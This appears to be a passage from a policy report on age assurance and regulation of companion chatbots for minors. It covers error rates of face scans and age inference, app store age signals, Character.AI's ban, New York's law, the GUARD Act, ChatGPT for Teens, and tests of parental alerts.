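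*Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, an earlier report by the Age Check Certification Scheme for the UK's data protection regulator, says that mean absolute error is inadequate on its own and recommends also reporting the standard deviation. For a gate at 18, the pass rate for each year of age would be even more useful.

### Differences by sex, birthplace and skin tone

An algorithm's pass rate can vary widely by sex and region of birth. Innovatrics's latest algorithm in the August 2025 results passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average at a threshold of 25, but it passed 17% of girls born in East Africa, 1.4% of girls born in East Asia and almost no boys born in Eastern Europe. Most algorithms passed girls more often than boys. The region with the highest pass rate differed between algorithms. An algorithm from Dermalog passed 31% of 17-year-old girls born in Eastern Europe and 13% of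 those born in East Africa.

These differences are usually discussed as unfairness to adults who have to prove their age, but they also affect minors. When the software overestimates a girl's age, the gate protects her less, so d is lower for her group than for the population as a whole.

Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. They did not measure skin tone, which they consider technically hard to recover from a photograph, and they expect algorithms to respond to many other features too, such as the shape of the jaw or cheekbones. They therefore cannot separate the effect of skin colour from the effects of those other features.

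Australia's evidence on skin tone is contested. The trial reported no significant difference in error rates between skin tone groups, but its material also acknowledged more errors for people with darker skin and for those aged 16 to 20. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that *The Guardian* reanalysed the data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The Age Check Certification Scheme accepts that vendors have too few Indigenous faces in their training data. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* attributes such gaps to a shortage of representative photographs, especially of children, which are hard to collect for legal and ethical reasons.

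### Inferring age from conversations and account behaviour

Age inference doesn't require the user to do anything. A model uses signals from the account to estimate the probability that it belongs to a minor, and the company decides how high that probability must be before it restricts the account. OpenAI's inputs include the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age or lacks information, it applies the safer version.

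A new age prediction may move an account to ChatGPT for Teens even after months on the adult version. The account stays active, but content such as sexual or romantic roleplay is restricted. Repeating the prediction lets the company correct early mistakes as it sees more of a user's behaviour, but an adult can also lose access to a familiar companion without having done anything new.

Character.AI built its own tool when it decided to stop open-ended chats for minors. Dupré's *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* reported that the company's chief executive said the tool would analyse users' chats and connected accounts. The announcement gave few other details. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the first lawsuit, called the plan for age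 checks "meaningless without transparency".

Inferring age from behaviour has weaknesses that a face scan does not. A new account offers little behaviour to analyse, so the company must either restrict it on little evidence or risk leaving a minor unprotected for a time. Families share accounts, which mixes the behaviour of adults and children. A teacher planning lessons for 14-year-olds may discuss the same topics as the students. Roleplay is a particular problem because an adult playing a 15-year-old wizard writes like a teenager, and a teenager playing a detective may write like an adult.

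Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI appears to have published how often its system misjudges users' ages, and OpenAI's help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The only available figure comes from a leak: The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million minors. The system may have improved since then.

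The 12% figure would also be more informative if OpenAI reported how often the system mistakes adults for minors, because any system can catch every minor by flagging everyone. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version, but complaints don't show how often this happens. They also miss the opposite error, since a 16-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to report it. To measure d, a company or an outside tester would have to run the system on a representative group of minors of known age and count how many it catches.

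### Age signals from app stores and devices

A phone or app store can determine a user's age once and pass the answer to apps, so each app doesn't have to do it separately. California enacted this approach in 2025 with AB 1043. According to a law firm's analysis, ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), operating systems and app stores must collect information about a user's age, and an app must request a signal when the user downloads and launches it. The signal gives one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. The app doesn't need to see a document or a face.

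Developers must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless they have "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different, in which case they must use that information. A chatbot company may well have such information, because users tell chatbots about their birthdays, homework and school years. ZwillGen therefore advises companies to plan for chat histories that plainly reveal a user's age. Such histories matter under California's companion chatbot law, because its extra protections for minors apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor.

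The signal is only as accurate as the age entered when the device is set up. If that age is false, every app on the device receives the same false age band, so AB 1043 may replace many self-declarations with one. A parent who sets up a child's phone has less reason to lie than the child does, which is the best argument for the approach. But if a child borrows a parent's tablet, apps still receive an adult signal. The law also appears to cover only downloaded applications, so someone who opens the same chatbot in a browser may send no signal. ZwillGen recommends attaching the signal to the user's account, which would also protect a known minor on the website, but not if the minor opens a second account in a browser.

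Since April 2026, Singapore has required app stores to stop users under 18 from downloading inappropriate apps, such as dating services. Koh lists identity documents, credit card details, face scans and usage patterns as ways to determine age. These methods make it harder to enter a false age, but each still has its own errors and burdens.

### Reusable and privacy-preserving credentials

With a reusable credential, a separate provider verifies a person's age once and issues a digital token showing, for example, that the holder is over 18. The person stores the token on a phone and presents it to a chatbot service, which confirms that it is genuine. The service does not need to learn the person's name or birth date, and in a well-designed system the provider does not need to learn which service the person visited.

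Companies already offer age tokens and reusable age checks. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes one-time and reusable tokens from Yoti, and encrypted tokens from One Click Group that work only on the user's device. One Click Group also uses facial recognition to tie the token to its owner. Biometric Update reports that Persona and two other identity companies have joined OpenAge, a system of reusable age checks that the compliance firm k-ID launched in November 2025.

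Credentials can spread errors from the original age check. If a provider wrongly certifies a 16-year-old as an adult, every service that accepts the token repeats the mistake. This is one reason to be cautious about basing credentials on facial age estimates. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers these estimates unsuitable for digital credentials at present, because a provider can't vouch for a probable age as a fixed fact. A credential also shows only that an adult obtained it, so an older brother can lend his phone unless the service confirms who is holding it. Tying the token more closely to its owner requires more frequent face scans.

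### What error rates mean for a whole service

Small error rates can affect many people on a large service. Character.AI is one example, and court filings in its bankruptcy show roughly how many accounts it has. AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026) puts the figures at more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. If the other 18.9 million belong to adults, minors hold a tenth of the accounts. The count of minors depends on what the company knows about its users' ages, so it probably leaves out those who have passed as adults. Some people also have several accounts or have abandoned theirs.

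Suppose an age check catches 90% of minors and misclassifies 5% of adults. Among 2.1 million minors and 18.9 million adults, it would catch 1.89 million minors, miss 210,000, and wrongly flag 945,000 adults. One in three flagged users would be an adult, because adults outnumber minors nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many errors.

A company can usually adjust how readily the check flags an account. The other rates in this table are also assumptions, chosen to show the effect of making the check stricter.

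| Minors caught (d) | Adults misclassified | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 630,000 | 189,000 | 11% |
| 90% | 5% | 210,000 | 945,000 | 33% |
| 98% | 20% | 42,000 | 3,780,000 | 65% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one flags about two more adults for each extra minor caught, while moving from the middle setting to the strict one flags about 17. Someone who is mainly concerned about teenage deaths might accept that tradeoff, particularly if adults can appeal easily. It is harder to defend if many of the flagged adults depend on the service and give up when asked for proof.

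The result also depends on who uses the service. If p is minors' share of users, as before, and f is the share of adults whom the check misclassifies, then

adults' share of flagged users = f(1 − p) / (dp + f(1 − p))

If a service flags 90% of minors (d) and wrongly flags 5% of adults (f), adults make up a third of those flagged when minors are a tenth of users. The adult share rises to 64% on a general assistant where only 3% of users are minors, and falls to 11% on a roleplay app where 30% are. The same software can therefore look much less accurate on one service than on another. The Age Check Certification Scheme recommends that companies offering yes-or-no checks publish the share of positive results that are correct, along with both kinds of accuracy rate.

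### Appeals and layered checks

Few services would treat the result of the first test as final. A layered system starts with a cheap test that requires little from users, such as age inference, and applies a stronger one only in doubtful cases. Similarly, Challenge-25 uses a face scan for everyone and a document check only for those who look under 25, so most adults never have to show a document.

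When a new age prediction moves an adult to the teenage version of ChatGPT, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, and Persona deletes the images within seven days. If the check confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account. Adults therefore don't have to prove their age repeatedly, but if the selfie check wrongly passes a 17-year-old, age prediction can no longer catch the mistake.

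Appeals of this kind correct false positives but not false negatives. The 210,000 minors whom the first check misses in the Character.AI example never reach the second one. Appeals can also increase the number of missed minors. Suppose that half of the wrongly flagged adults pass a selfie check, four fifths of the others show a document, and the rest give up. Suppose also that half of the flagged minors try the selfie check and 5% of those pass. These rates are also invented.

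| After appeals | First check catches 90% of minors, misclassifies 5% of adults | First check catches 98% of minors, misclassifies 20% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who must take a selfie | 945,000 | 3,780,000 |
| Adults who then need a document | 472,500 | 1,890,000 |
| Adults who stay restricted | 94,500 | 378,000 |
| Minors with adult access | 257,250 | 93,450 |

Appeals lift the restrictions on nine tenths of wrongly flagged adults in both cases, which makes a strict first check easier to tolerate. Under these assumptions, the strict version keeps out about 164,000 more minors, but it also leaves 283,500 more adults restricted and makes 2.8 million more take a selfie. These results depend heavily on how many adults give up, and nobody has published that number for a companion service. Adults who are ashamed of using a companion or are in crisis may be among the least likely to appeal.

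## Bans on companion chat for under-18s

Once a service has classed a user as a minor, its most drastic option is to block companion chat altogether. A ban has one advantage over filtering the chatbot's replies, because nobody has to predict which replies will do harm. It prevents a character from encouraging a 14-year-old to hurt herself, but it also takes away any benefit she got from the conversations.

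Bans differ in what they cover. Character.AI removed one feature from its own service. New York has prohibited a list of chatbot behaviours. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar minors from any chatbot that counts as a companion.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could keep their accounts, and the company promised them other ways to use characters, such as creating videos, stories and streams. It attributed the change partly to questions from regulators, and several families were also suing it.

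The falling limit tapered teenagers' access over 27 days. A teenager who chatted for 40 minutes a day would not have been affected at first, while one who chatted for five hours a day immediately lost three. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not addressed what a sudden loss of access might do to young users who had become dependent. She also objected that the features that foster dependence remained, for adults as well as children.

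The company followed the announcement with changes. eSafety lists age assurance and the restriction on open-ended chat among the improvements that Character.AI had made or planned since the regulator questioned it in October 2025. Court filings in Character.AI's bankruptcy still attribute more than 2.1 million American accounts to minors. A minor may keep an account for stories and videos, so this doesn't show that the ban failed. Knowing how many minors the age check missed and where the others went would be more informative.

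Teenagers can easily avoid one company's ban by switching to another service, which may be worse. If Chai, Chub AI and Nomi still had no crisis protocol in late November, a teenager who left Character.AI for one of them moved to a service with weaker safeguards.

### New York's twelve prohibited behaviours

A law can close that route by covering every service at once. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored the law and developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate.

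The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language, by text or voice, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A system need not have a persona or show affection to be covered, so the law covers both ChatGPT and Replika. Its narrow exemptions are for systems a business uses internally, and for systems that only provide customer service, efficiency improvements, or research or technical assistance and cannot respond on other topics.

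Minors may still use a covered chatbot, but its operator must remove twelve "unsafe" features. The examples in the table do not come from the statute.

| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or has human emotions | Playing a medieval knight |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "I'm your best friend" |
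| Present replies as its own opinions, or make emotional appeals | "I'd be sad if you left" |
| Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Praising a weak essay |
| Bring up the user's emotions unprompted | "You seem lonely tonight" |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking about last week's row with a parent |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Claiming to be conscious |
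| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Advice on hiding an eating disorder |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | "Don't tell your parents about us" |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Prolonging a chat that a safety rule should end |
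| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Erotic roleplay |

Together, these rules amount to a ban on companion AI for minors. A chatbot that follows them can explain photosynthesis, but it cannot act as a friend and can barely remember the user from one day to the next. The rules also prohibit most roleplay, however innocent, because nearly every fictional character is human or at least alive. They block a 16-year-old who wants to interview Sherlock Holmes for an English assignment as well as one who wants a chatbot boyfriend.

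Some of the rules are vague. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft prohibited only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final text dropped that condition, so even "That's a smart question" might break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asks in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

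More seriously, two of the rules could make the chatbot less safe. Teenagers often only hint at suicidal thoughts, so a careful listener would remember what a girl said on Monday and ask on Thursday how she was feeling. Read literally, the statute prohibits the chatbot from using what she said on Monday about her mental health, and it may also prohibit the unprompted question. The statute leaves New York's existing companion law and its safeguards in force, and the attorney general can settle the conflict by regulation. Until then, an operator worried about penalties has a reason to make its chatbot ask teenagers how they are feeling less often.

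### How an operator shows that a user is an adult

The statute defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. An operator still cannot avoid the restrictions by not asking users' ages. It may offer the prohibited features only if the user is not a covered minor and it has used an approved method to determine this, so users whose ages it has not checked get the restricted chatbot.

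Until the attorney general's detailed rules are in force, operators must use a "reasonable" method to check users' ages that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. A user's own statement about their age counts only if they claim to be a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information right after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

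The statute sets no maximum error rate, so the protection could vary greatly depending on who supplies the face scan. The attorney general could fix this by regulation, but there is little time. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators have only about two months between the signing and the effective date.

The attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text does not specify whether each user, conversation or message counts as a violation. If each user counted once, offering prohibited features to 1,000 minors could cost an operator $25 million. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticised an earlier version that would also have let individuals sue for punitive damages.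 The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

These penalties apply to operators, meaning those who provide a chatbot to users. Popular AI observes that the law does not expressly prohibit people from running a model privately on their own computers, so a technically skilled teenager can still run a companion chatbot that no operator supervises.

### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would apply nationally and go further than New York. If a company's age check classed a user as a minor, the company would have to block that user from all its AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 at the end of April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The committee replaced the bill's whole text and made important changes.

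| | Original text, October 2025 | Committee text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot a companion | Human-like responses and a design that encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulating a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, with signs of affection, emotional disclosures by the user, or a persona |
| Who must prove their age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
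| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Offence of encouraging suicide or self-harm | Applies whatever the user's age | Applies only when the user is a minor |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Most of the changes narrow the bill. The change to the suicide offence is the most troubling. The original bill would have made it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encouraged anyone to commit suicide. Under the committee text, the offence no longer applies when the person encouraged is an adult. Other laws might still apply, but the revised bill protects adults mainly through disclosures, such as the statement that the chatbot is not human.

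A company could verify age with an identity document, or with age information that a bank, device or app store had taken from verified identification. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method of determining whether a user is an adult, which probably allows face scans. A self-declared birth date would not be enough, and a company could not assume that someone was an adult because they shared a device or internet address with one.

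When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Unlike Character.AI's falling limit, this would cut off everyone at once, including adults who had not yet verified their age. A company could gradually reduce minors' access during the 180 days, but the bill would not require it to.

The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May 2026 and appears to have stalled. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced a House version, but that earlier children's bills had passed the Senate and died in the House. In the summer, another Senate committee advanced four more proposals on children's online safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes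 a coming conflict with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless". According to IAPP, one House bill on chatbots would require disclosures, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of continuous use, but would not impose a ban.

In November, senators hoped to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill. The measure described in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) is a different Hawley bill, which would help victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

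### Other states and Australia

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and lists bans on access by minors separately from age assurance. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington have enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such laws typically require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. Some also restrict sexual content and simulated romance with children.

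California came close to a ban in 2025. A bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. This standard is very hard to meet, because a company can hardly show that a language model will never produce a given reply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes his worry that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban", when teenagers need to learn to use AI safely.

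The legislature tried again in 2026. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, shows that the Assembly passed AB 2023 and the Senate passed SB 1119, both of which target manipulative features. The Senate also passed SB 867, a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys. In September Newsom signed a law that takes a different approach by requiring developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, as Xinhua reported in *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Developers must also show what they did about the risks they find. New York instead prohibits certain chatbot behavior with minors.

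Australia's online safety codes and standards require services to keep sexually explicit material and material that encourages self-harm from anyone under 18. As eSafety describes this rule, it does not stop a companion from telling a 15-year-old that it loves her, provided the conversation contains no such material. The rule still depends on age assurance, and eSafety found that none of the four companion services it questioned had a robust system between July and September 2025. They relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age.

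Chub AI responded to the regulator by withdrawing from Australia. At the time it had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, so compliance might have cost it more than the market was worth. The withdrawal directly protects few children, since only about 0.4% of Australians aged 10 to 17, or roughly 10,000 people, had ever used Chub AI, compared with 5% who had used Character.AI. It also shuts out adults, whom the content rule was not meant to exclude. The block works by internet address, so both groups can probably avoid it with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

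### Two definitions applied to three products

All these laws must define the chatbots they regulate, and *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), also by the Future of Privacy Forum, warns that definitions vary widely between bills. To show the practical effect, the examples below apply New York's definition and the committee text of the GUARD Act to a romance app, an open-ended homework assistant that remembers its users, and a video game innkeeper who talks only about the game. These readings follow the wording of the texts, and a court or regulator could reach different ones.

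| Product | New York | GUARD Act, committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Covered. It could serve minors only by ceasing to be a romance app | A companion. Minors lose access and adults must prove their age |
| Homework assistant with memory | Covered. It may serve minors without flattery or personal details from earlier sessions | Probably not a companion, unless it takes on a persona or becomes a confidant |
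| Game innkeeper | Covered, since games have no exemption. It may not present itself to minors as alive | Probably not even a chatbot, because its replies are limited to a narrow purpose |

Both definitions cover the romance app, the case legislators mostly have in mind. They differ most on the innkeeper. New York's law treats the character as an unsafe feature simply because it pretends to be a living person. Under the GUARD Act, it is a companion only if it can discuss other subjects and also simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the player.

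The homework assistant is the hardest case because its status under the GUARD Act could change mid-conversation. Suppose a student makes an emotional disclosure, such as that she has failed an exam and cannot tell her mother. If the assistant comforts her and asks about it the following week, it arguably "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship", which would make it a companion that she may not use. This would happen often, since many children discuss their feelings with general assistants. The company could verify every user's age and exclude minors, or it could make the assistant less warm, which would make compliance easier but might make the assistant worse at helping her.

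Changing the definition of a companion chatbot would replace one difficulty with another. The original GUARD Act covered chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, so a company could argue that its product was built for something else. California's 2025 companion law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which describes almost any modern assistant. A test based on behaviour, such as the committee's, avoids both problems, but a company may not know that its chatbot has become a companion until after the conversation.

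A complete ban needs a much more precise definition than a list of prohibited behaviours does. When New York's definition covers a harmless AI tutor, a teenager can still use it, but it won't praise her. Under the GUARD Act, the same mistake would stop her from using the tutor at all. The committee was therefore right to narrow the bill's definition.

### The dispute over a clear line

Supporters of bans argue that companies have had their chance to make companions safe for children. In the month Character.AI announced its ban, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a character on the service modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Nolan also describes internal Meta guidelines that reportedly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed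 them. A filter has to work in every conversation. Parents cannot check whether it does, but checking whether a 14-year-old can open the app is much easier.

The moral argument for a ban doesn't depend on how often filters fail. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as AFP reported in *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). On this view, companies shouldn't sell simulated love to children even when the chatbot works as intended. Bereaved parents have been the most persuasive advocates of the GUARD Act. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reports that more than 400 parents wrote to the Senate committee in support. The mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended the vote.

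These bans set a clear age limit but are much less clear about what counts as a companion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the definitions in the original GUARD Act could cover search engines and customer service, and that companies facing steep fines would exclude minors from any service that might be covered. Tech:NYC, an industry group, similarly fears that New York's law will restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants.

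The committee text resolves part of EFF's objection, because a search engine that summarises web pages does not simulate a relationship. The concern about excessive caution remains, because the maximum penalty is now two and a half times as high and a general assistant can still become a companion through what its users confide. In New York, Tech:NYC's concern is stronger for open-ended assistants than for specialised ones. A coding assistant that can discuss only coding may qualify for an exemption. An open-ended tutor may continue to serve minors without the prohibited features, but its operator might decide that doing so is not worth the risk.

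EFF also objects that the bill treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, with no provision for parental consent and no appeal against a mistaken age check. The committee text changed none of this. An appeal process would be easy to add and would barely weaken the ban. Parental consent is harder to add, because it would turn the ban into a default that parents could switch off. EFF adds that teenagers use chatbots to explore their identities and ask questions without shame. That benefit is plausible for a gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, but a parental consent provision would not help him.

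Ambrose would leave more of the decision to families, because their children's needs differ. The think tank's report gives qualified praise to the CHATBOT Act, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

Parental controls help only if parents know about the app and set them up in time. The California committee's analysis describes J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself and lost 20 pounds over six months. His mother discovered his Character.AI conversations only when she searched his phone while he slept. A ban would not have depended on her knowing about the app, but it would have required Character.AI to recognise J.F. as a minor, and face scans misjudge 17-year-olds most often.

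## Separate versions for teenagers

Unlike a ban, age-appropriate design keeps minors on the service in a changed version, usually with content limits, safer default settings, time limits and parental controls. A teenager who still has a chatbot has less reason to look for another one. In the earlier invented example, a ban keeps out 60% of the minors it identifies and prevents half the harm to those it keeps out, or 30% of the harm to all identified minors. If 90% of identified minors stayed on a teenage version instead, that version would match the ban by preventing a third of the harm to those who stayed. Nobody has measured how much harm any existing teenage version prevents.

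### The UK Children's Code

The usual model is the UK's Children's Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that handle children's data. Since September 2021, companies have had to follow it if under-18s are likely to use their service, even if it is aimed at adults, according to Parent Zone's *The Children's Code*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator behind the code, says the standards "do not ban or specifically prescribe". Companies must instead treat the child's best interests as the primary consideration when they design a service.

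The Code is most specific about defaults. Privacy settings must be high and location tracking must be off by default, unless the company has a compelling reason to do otherwise. Companies should collect as little data as they can and usually should not share it. They also must not nudge children into giving up data or privacy, for example by making the "share" button more prominent than the alternative, according to the ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children's code*. A service may have to remove a risky feature for children.

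The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children’s code* tells companies to establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk, or else to apply the Code to everyone. A company that takes the second option gives adults the same protection as children and does not need to check anyone's age.

The Code is limited as a model for companion AI because it regulates data rather than conversation. It affects what a chatbot remembers and which settings are on by default for a child. Under the Code, a companion could keep a 14-year-old's secrets private and still tell her every night that it can't live without her.

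### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

OpenAI's version for teenagers tries to regulate conversation. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it would automatically include anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whose age it predicts to be under 18. These users get the same chatbot with additional instructions, filters and settings.

The main filter, "Reduce sensitive content", makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Teenagers cannot turn it off, though a parent with a linked account may be able to, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*. Under separate rules that OpenAI described at the launch, the model should avoid romantic talk with under-18s, not make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything.

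These rules resemble New York's list of prohibited behaviours but differ greatly on memory. ChatGPT can use saved memories with teenagers by default in most places, while New York will prohibit chatbots from using a minor's personal information from earlier sessions. OpenAI will probably have to change that setting for New York teenagers in January.

Parents get further controls if they link their account to their teenager's. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. The table lists the main settings from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

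| Setting | What a linked parent can do | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Turn off the extra filter | On |
| Saved memories | Stop ChatGPT from using stored facts about the teenager | On where available |
| Model training | Stop OpenAI from using the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |
| Voice and image generation | Remove either feature | On |
| Study hours | Start new chats in a tutoring mode at set times | Off |
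| Quiet hours | Block ChatGPT at set times | Off |
| Safety notifications | Receive alerts about serious concerns | On |

The content filter protects teenagers by default, but the time limits have no effect until someone sets them. Training on teenagers' conversations unless someone objects is hard to reconcile with the Children's Code's principle of collecting as little data as possible.

Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations. They may receive an alert if trained reviewers at OpenAI identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI permanently closes the teenager's account over violent conversations. The company is gradually adding alerts for temporary suspensions. Alerts briefly describe the type of concern, without a transcript. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but OpenAI tells the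 parent if the teenager does it.

### Meta withdraws its characters

Meta started with a similar plan for the AI characters on its apps. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) said that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Parents would be able to block individual characters, switch off all character chats and see which topics their children discussed. They could already limit a teenager's total time on an app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

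Three months later, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to all its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covers people who say they are adults but whom Meta's age prediction flags as suspected teenagers. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta disclosed the pause quietly in an update to an old blog post, days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that its platform exposed children to sexual exploitation. Meta gave no date for the characters' return.

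Meta banned one product for minors and redesigned another, its general assistant. Teenagers can still use the assistant, which has its own content limits, so a 15-year-old who wants a confidant can try it. In July 2026 Meta started telling parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their child discusses suicide or self-harm with the assistant, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*. In October it brought supervision to the separate Meta AI app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026), and extended its parental alerts to cover teenagers who repeatedly search for self-harm material on Facebook.

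### Do the alerts arrive?

The most thorough test of a teenage chatbot is in *ChatGPT for Teens*, for which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the August launch. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers, aged 13 to 17, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations were explicit from the start and lasted from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

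OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but added this to its help pages only afterwards. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, and others for longer. Fowler, a member of the institute's team, replies in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that alerts also failed well after the three hours had passed.

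The institute does not say how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. If it was six, six conversations without an alert would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a system that alerts parents up to 39% of the time. That would be a bad safety system, but it would be different from one that never notices a first disclosure.

Alerts did arrive in the institute's longer tests, in which testers used the same account for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two, both within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither of these two alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the conversations continued.

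The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. This is possible, but four alerts from two accounts are weak evidence for it. The older accounts had also been linked for longer and had sent hundreds more prompts, so the system had many more chances to send an alert. "Two alerts across 450 prompts" is also not a detection rate, because psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, and a parent needs one timely alert rather than an alert for each of them.

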